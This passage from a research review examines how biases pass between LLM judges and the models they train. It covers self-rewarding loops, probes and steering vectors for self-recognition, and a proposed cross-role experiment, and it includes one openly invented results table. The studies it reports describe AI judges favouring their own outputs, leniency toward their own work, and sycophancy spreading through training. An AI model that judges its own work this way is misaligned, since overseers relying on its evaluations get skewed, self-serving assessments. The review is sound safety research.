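Kim and Choi conclude that undesirable dispositions reach the student's answers and that this is a safety risk. The strongest support for this conclusion comes from the harsh judge with invented words, where the underlying preference and the implied choice both moved in the judge's direction. With the rude judge and numbers, the two measures moved in opposite directions. All the questions were about the student's own manner, such as its reply style, so the experiment doesn't show that the students became ruder to users.

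They also suggest screening judges by measuring absorption before training. This measure correctly predicted the initial direction of transfer in the nine cells with the strongest alignment, and the other three showed no transfer. By the final update, however, its correlation with transfer across the twelve cells was only 0.14.

It is unclear how far these results extend to deployed systems. The students have only 1 to 2 billion parameters and were trained for 80 updates, and the preprint dates from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat the work. In one cell that Kim and Choi trained for 160 updates, transfer peaked at 0.100 near update 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end. The form of the score may matter even more, because a log-probability can rank eight lists by tiny differences. A judge that writes a grade from 1 to 10 would give many of those lists the same grade and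 lose much of the ranking that passed the preference to the student.

### Models that supply their own reward

In these experiments, the student's weights change while the judge's stay fixed, so the bias passes between two copies of a model through the scores. If one model both answers and judges during training, its bias could also pass through the shared weights. Several studies train models on their own judgments, but most measure only performance. *RLSR* (2025) reports large gains on arithmetic puzzles and integration problems. *Grad2Reward* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned nearly as well from its own judgments as from those of larger models.

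Some methods reward text that the model is already likely to produce. The theoretical analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the model's own log-probability as the reward, so each round makes likely answers even more likely. Kim and Choi's own-model judges have almost the same effect, because the part of the score that paired judges share has a correlation of 0.98 or higher with the student's own log-likelihood.

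Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measured errors in rewards that a model derives from its own answers. In one common method, the model answers a question several times and rewards whichever answer is most frequent. Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, two are right, and one gives a different wrong answer. The five matching attempts get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong. Tan and colleagues found that these errors accumulate during training and increasingly favour wrong answers. Their comparison of rewards with the correct answers shows that training on these rewards reinforces confident mistakes, but they did not test the same bias in both the assistant and evaluator roles.

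In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a 4B version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments, then compared every pair in both orders to decide which deserved more reward. They trained the model only on its arguments, but this also changed the judge because both roles used the same weights.

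After training, the model was less sensitive to order as an assistant but more sensitive as a judge. As an assistant, it changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas in 6.6% of cases when the options were swapped, down from 14.3%. As a judge of 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it changed its preference when the order changed in 38.5% of pairs, up from about 30%. With ties included, the share of pairs it left unresolved rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. On the pairs it could resolve both before and after training, its agreement with human ratings stayed at about 82%.

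The same bias therefore shrank in one role and grew in the other. But choosing between two actions is a different task from comparing two arguments, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each configuration once and had no fixed judge for comparison.

The results also show why a judge that changes shouldn't be used to measure its own progress. The share of indirect advice in the model's answers fell by 19 percentage points according to its own scoring, but by 10.6 points according to a larger Gemma model that took no part in the training. The gap may come partly from the larger model's different standards and partly from the change in the smaller model's standards.

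A frozen copy of the starting model would make a better control. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses one as the judge in a baseline. An experimenter could plant a preference in the judge, then train one student with that judge frozen and another with a judge that shares the student's weights as they change. The experimenter could then test both students as writers and as judges of a fixed pool of candidates. If the preference grew more in the second student, updating the judge along with the student would have strengthened the bias.

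## Probes and steering vectors for self-recognition

In fine-tuning experiments, researchers change a model's weights and then examine its answers. With open-weight models, they can also read and change the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the answer. This lets them look for an internal signal that the model might use both when it writes and when it judges.

### From activations to a direction

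A language model processes a prompt in layers, usually several dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so any information the model computes about a text has to reach the end of the prompt before it can affect the answer.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property of the text from these numbers. For activations *h*, it computes

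$$\text{score} = w\cdot h + b$$

where the experimenter fits *w* and *b* on labelled examples. A probe for authorship might learn to give positive scores to the model's own text and negative scores to other text.

A steering vector is a list of the same length that the experimenter adds to the activations. The usual way to build one is to run two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract the average activations:

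$$v = \bar h_{\text{own}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose each token had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for the model's own text and (1, 1) for other text. The vector *v* would be the difference, (2, 0). Steering adds a multiple of *v* to a token's activations *h*, giving *h* + α*v*. The experimenter can also remove the direction by scaling *v* to length 1 and subtracting the part of *h* that lies along it, which would turn (3, 5) into (0, 5). The weights *w* of a trained probe can also serve as a steering vector. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) builds vectors both ways.

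Averaging cancels random variation between texts, but every consistent difference stays in the vector. If the model's own texts are also longer and more cheerful than the others, the vector will encode length and cheerfulness too.

### Information a model has but doesn't use

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish a model's own one- or two-sentence news summaries from human ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 without access to the prompt that had produced the summary. Perplexity alone scored 0.48, about the same as guessing. Because the comparison was with human text, the probe may have detected AI writing in general rather than Llama's own.

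A model can carry such information without using it in its answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Probes separated the human texts from the AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and they often leaned towards "AI" more for the human texts. In a pilot with commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI-written, respectively.

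Steering tests whether the model uses the information a probe reads. If changing the activations along a direction changes the answer, the direction has a causal effect. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that a model's activations carried easily readable information about its own uncertainty, but steering along many of the directions that carried this information barely changed that uncertainty.

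Adding a large enough steering vector may also cause behaviour that its direction doesn't normally influence. Removing the direction from the model's activations is therefore a useful second test, and adding random vectors of the same size shows how much any disturbance would change the behaviour.

### A vector for claiming authorship

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery built the first widely cited vector of this kind, in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. (Arjun Panickssery led the 2024 experiments on recognition training.) They first showed Llama pairs of texts and asked which one it had written. It did surprisingly well, partly because its texts were usually longer and it used length as a cue.

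With all the texts trimmed to the same length, Llama lost most or all of its ability to tell its own text from that of other chat models. It could still tell its own text from human writing, though mostly less accurately. When given one text at a time, it did so with 52% to 66% accuracy across four datasets.

Llama may have learned in post-training how to use a text's length to judge authorship, because the base model, which has had no chat training, also detected the difference in length but identified the shorter texts as its own.

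Ackerman and Panickssery built the vector by contrasting Llama's writing with human writing. They selected 734 pairs of texts that Llama had judged confidently and correctly, then asked it again who wrote each text, alternating "Me" and "Someone else" between options A and B. Llama got both texts right in 290 pairs. The vector is the difference between Llama's average activations for its own texts and for the human ones, measured near the point where it answers.

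This difference might include a push towards particular words, such as "I" or "Yes". The researchers therefore built a second vector, *n*, from simple prompts telling the model to output such words, and removed its direction from the first:

$$v' = v - \frac{v\cdot n}{n\cdot n}\,n$$

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding or subtracting the vector around layers 14 to 16 | Llama claimed or denied authorship up to 100% of the time, whoever had written the text |
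| Removing it at layer 16 | Claims fell from about 50% to under 30% |
| Adding or subtracting it only on the tokens of the text being judged | Changed the claims, and changed which of two texts Llama picked as its own |
| Removing it only from those tokens | Llama's confidence in the right answer fell in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect |
| Adding it during an unrelated yes-or-no task | No effect at layer 16, though subtracting it had a modest one |
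| Removing it from the base model | No effect |

The removal test at layer 16 is good evidence that Llama relies on this direction when it claims a text as its own, but what the direction represents is less clear. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technical. The direction may represent text that sounds like a chat assistant, which would fit Llama's difficulty in telling its own text from other chat models' text after trimming.

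With steering, Llama claimed authorship of every text 100% of the time, so steering changed its tendency to claim authorship, not its ability to tell authors apart. These experiments didn't test which text Llama judged better, so they can't show whether the vector affects self-preference.

### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, applied the method to preference. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose between its own one-sentence news summaries and GPT-3.5's, and the team compared its choices with the majority vote of a panel made up of Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They classed Llama's votes for its own summary as legitimate self-preference (*justified votes*) if the panel agreed and harmful self-preference (*biased votes*) if it didn't. They classed votes for GPT-3.5's summary as *unbiased agreement* if the panel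 also chose it. The classes leave out cases where Llama chose GPT-3.5's summary but the panel preferred Llama's.

The team built vectors in two ways. The first method subtracted the average activations for biased votes from those for unbiased votes. The second used gradient descent to find a vector that made the rival's summary the more likely choice in strongly biased votes. The team applied each method both with the summaries' sources hidden and with labels showing which summary was Llama's, producing four vectors. The baselines were a warning about self-preference in the prompt and fine-tuning on the panel's choices with direct preference optimisation.

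| Method | Biased votes changed | Justified votes for itself changed | Correct votes for the rival changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Preference fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaging, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaging, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimisation, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimisation, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |

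A good method would change many of the biased votes (first column) and few of the correct ones (other two columns). Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the biased votes, but they also changed many correct ones.

The net effect on accuracy depends on how common each class is. Suppose a judge casts 100 votes, of which 20 are biased, 40 are justified votes for itself, and 40 are justified votes for the rival. With authors hidden, the averaged vector would correct 19 of the biased votes but spoil 35 of the justified votes for itself and 9 of those for the rival, reducing the number of correct votes from 80 to about 55. Preference fine-tuning would leave 82 correct, but it had the advantage of training on examples from all three classes.

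The prompting row is hard to believe as printed, because the warning would have had to reverse every justified vote for Llama's own summary and none of the biased ones. The row would make more sense if its last two figures were the share of votes kept, in which case the warning had almost no effect.

Barzdukas and colleagues take the poor stability as a sign that self-preference involves several directions or isn't linear. A simpler explanation for the averaged vectors' effect is that they push Llama towards the rival's summary, since they reversed nearly all of its votes for itself, justified or not, and left most of its votes for the rival unchanged. Such a direction would represent which summary Llama chose, but not whether the choice was justified. Contrasting Llama's biased votes for itself with its justified ones would help isolate the bias, because Llama picks its own summary in both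 sets and the choice would cancel out.

The labels are also uncertain. People who checked 283 of the panel's decisions agreed with 80% overall but with only 44% in the biased class. Each decision was between two summaries, so when people disagreed with the panel, they chose the same summary as Llama. By the human standard, Llama was right in more than half of the "biased" class, and the most effective vectors reversed nearly all of its votes there.

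### Whose turn the text is in

A model can also treat a text as its own because of where it appears in the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same neutral text in the assistant's, the user's or the system's message. Here, a text is the model's "own" if it was in the assistant's message, regardless of who wrote it. They tested 25 open-weight models from 14 developers, including Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash.

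Thirteen models represented the text distinctly when it was in the assistant's message. Seven of them also tended to answer "you" when asked who wrote it, and none of the other twelve models did. Qwen3.8-27B gave this answer a probability of 0.77 when the text was in its own message and at most 0.07 when the text was elsewhere.

The researchers then found the eight directions at each layer along which activations differed most between a text in the assistant's message and the same text in the user's. They replaced the activations along those directions with the values from the user's version. In all six of the seven models they tested this way, including one tested both with and without reasoning, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less. Replacing eight random directions instead changed the rate by at most 0.15, only slightly less than the smallest change from the directions they had found,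 which was 0.17.

The same edits also affected the model's behavior in a number-guessing game with no questions about authorship. In one message, the writer said they had chosen the secret number, so the model had to act as the chooser if it had written that message and as the guesser otherwise. Whenever the edits changed the model's role, they changed it in the predicted direction.

So models use this signal in more than one kind of task. They could also use it when judging quality, but Li, Li and colleagues did not ask their models to do that. Editing these directions while a model rates a patch from its own previous turn would test whether the leniency Khullar and colleagues found depends on them.

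### Two kinds of recognition

G. and Lindsey studied self-recognition from the text itself. They measured *entropy*, a model's uncertainty about the next token, while five chat models read their own and one another's answers. Each model was less uncertain when reading its own answers. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) in models of around 70 billion parameters and close to zero at around 2 billion.

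They also followed OLMo-3 32B through its training. The base model had no such gap. The gap appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn, and preference training extended it to other positions. This supports St. Amand and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to recognise their own text incidentally during post-training, at least in this implicit sense.

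Explicit reports of authorship seem to work differently. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. They could reverse its judgment by replacing its stored activations for the user's request with those for a related request. Applying only the part of this change along the entropy and surprise directions had no effect, while applying only the rest reproduced the full effect.

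Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour familiar wording. If so, the judges' preference may depend on the implicit kind of recognition, and a vector that changes what a model claims to have written might not change its preferences. This would also help explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found correlations of at most 0.16 between perplexity and Llama's authorship claims.

The separation isn't complete, however. In further work on Llama 3.1 70B, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) changed the model's explicit claims about who wrote short summaries by steering along an entropy direction. Without steering, the model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. The strongest steering raised both averages to about 0.99 in one direction and lowered both to about 0.05 in the opposite direction.

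Most of that effect came from steering the tokens before the summary. When G. steered only the summary's tokens, the model denied writing its summaries, whichever direction G. steered in. Ackerman and Panickssery, however, could make a model either claim or deny authorship by steering only the text's tokens. The studies used different models and steering vectors, and the newer one tested only 40 summaries, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

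### Taking a direction from writing to judging

To find out whether the two roles share a signal, the direction has to come from one role and the intervention has to take place in the other. For self-preference, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Record the model's activations as it writes answers to users, and as it reads other models' answers to the same requests in the assistant's turn.
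2. Subtract the averages to get a writing direction.
3. Have the model judge a fixed candidate pool with no authors named, and add or remove the direction while it judges.
4. Repeat with random directions of the same size, a style direction and a quality direction. The style direction could come from formal and casual versions of the same answers, and the quality direction from right and wrong answers by other models.

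A control by G. and Lindsey gives some reason to expect a usable direction in step 2. They kept the model and chat format the same and replaced only the model's answers with Qwen's. The activations that tracked entropy and surprise lay in nearly perpendicular directions for the model's own answers and for Qwen's.

The style control matters because models may identify authors mainly by style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) attributes models' guesses about who wrote a piece of code to surface cues. Its five models recognised their own code with a balanced accuracy of between 49% and 58% when they saw one program at a time.

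An invented set of results shows how the controls would work:

| Direction removed from the judge | Votes for own answer when it is wrong | Votes for own answer when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% |
| Writing direction | 45% | 89% |
| Random (average of many) | 58% | 89% |
| Style | 47% | 88% |
| Quality | 59% | 70% |

Removing the writing direction lowers harmful self-preference by 13 points more than removing a random one, and barely affects deserved votes. But removing the style direction has nearly the same effect. The next step would be to subtract the style component from the writing direction and test what is left. If the judge's harmful votes then stay near 58%, familiar style explains the effect and authorship adds little.

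The experimenter should repeat this with several kinds of text, because a direction fitted to one kind can evidently point the wrong way on another. Laubrock fine-tuned a model on data that included 2,000 labelled authorship judgments of news texts. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but became inverted on chat messages, where they followed a probe trained on news.

The same design works for other biases. For sycophancy, the writing direction would be the model's average activations while it writes sycophantic answers minus its average activations while it writes honest ones.

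A positive result would show that both roles use the same signal, but it would not show bias transfer as defined earlier. Combining the test with fine-tuning could show whether bias transfers through that signal. If training on sycophantic answers made a judge choose such answers 8 points more often than the control copy, and removing the writing direction eliminated that difference, the bias would probably have passed through that direction.

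No published study appears to have run this cross-role test. Ackerman and Panickssery built and tested their vector mostly on questions about authorship, and Barzdukas and colleagues built and tested theirs on comparisons of quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) steers three open-weight judges along directions for scoring biases and compares the effects with those of random directions and of directions for other biases. These are some of the right controls, but the paper studies only the evaluator role.

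*Persona Matters* (2026) has the closest design. It uses steering vectors for seven personality traits both when generating student answers and when scoring them. Each of its three models scored 4,500 answers under 15 settings, including one without steering. Comparing the scores by scorer and writer setting could show whether a scorer steered towards a trait favours answers written under the same trait. But because the vectors represent personality traits, the experiment doesn't test whether a signal that the model wrote an answer affects how it scores that answer.
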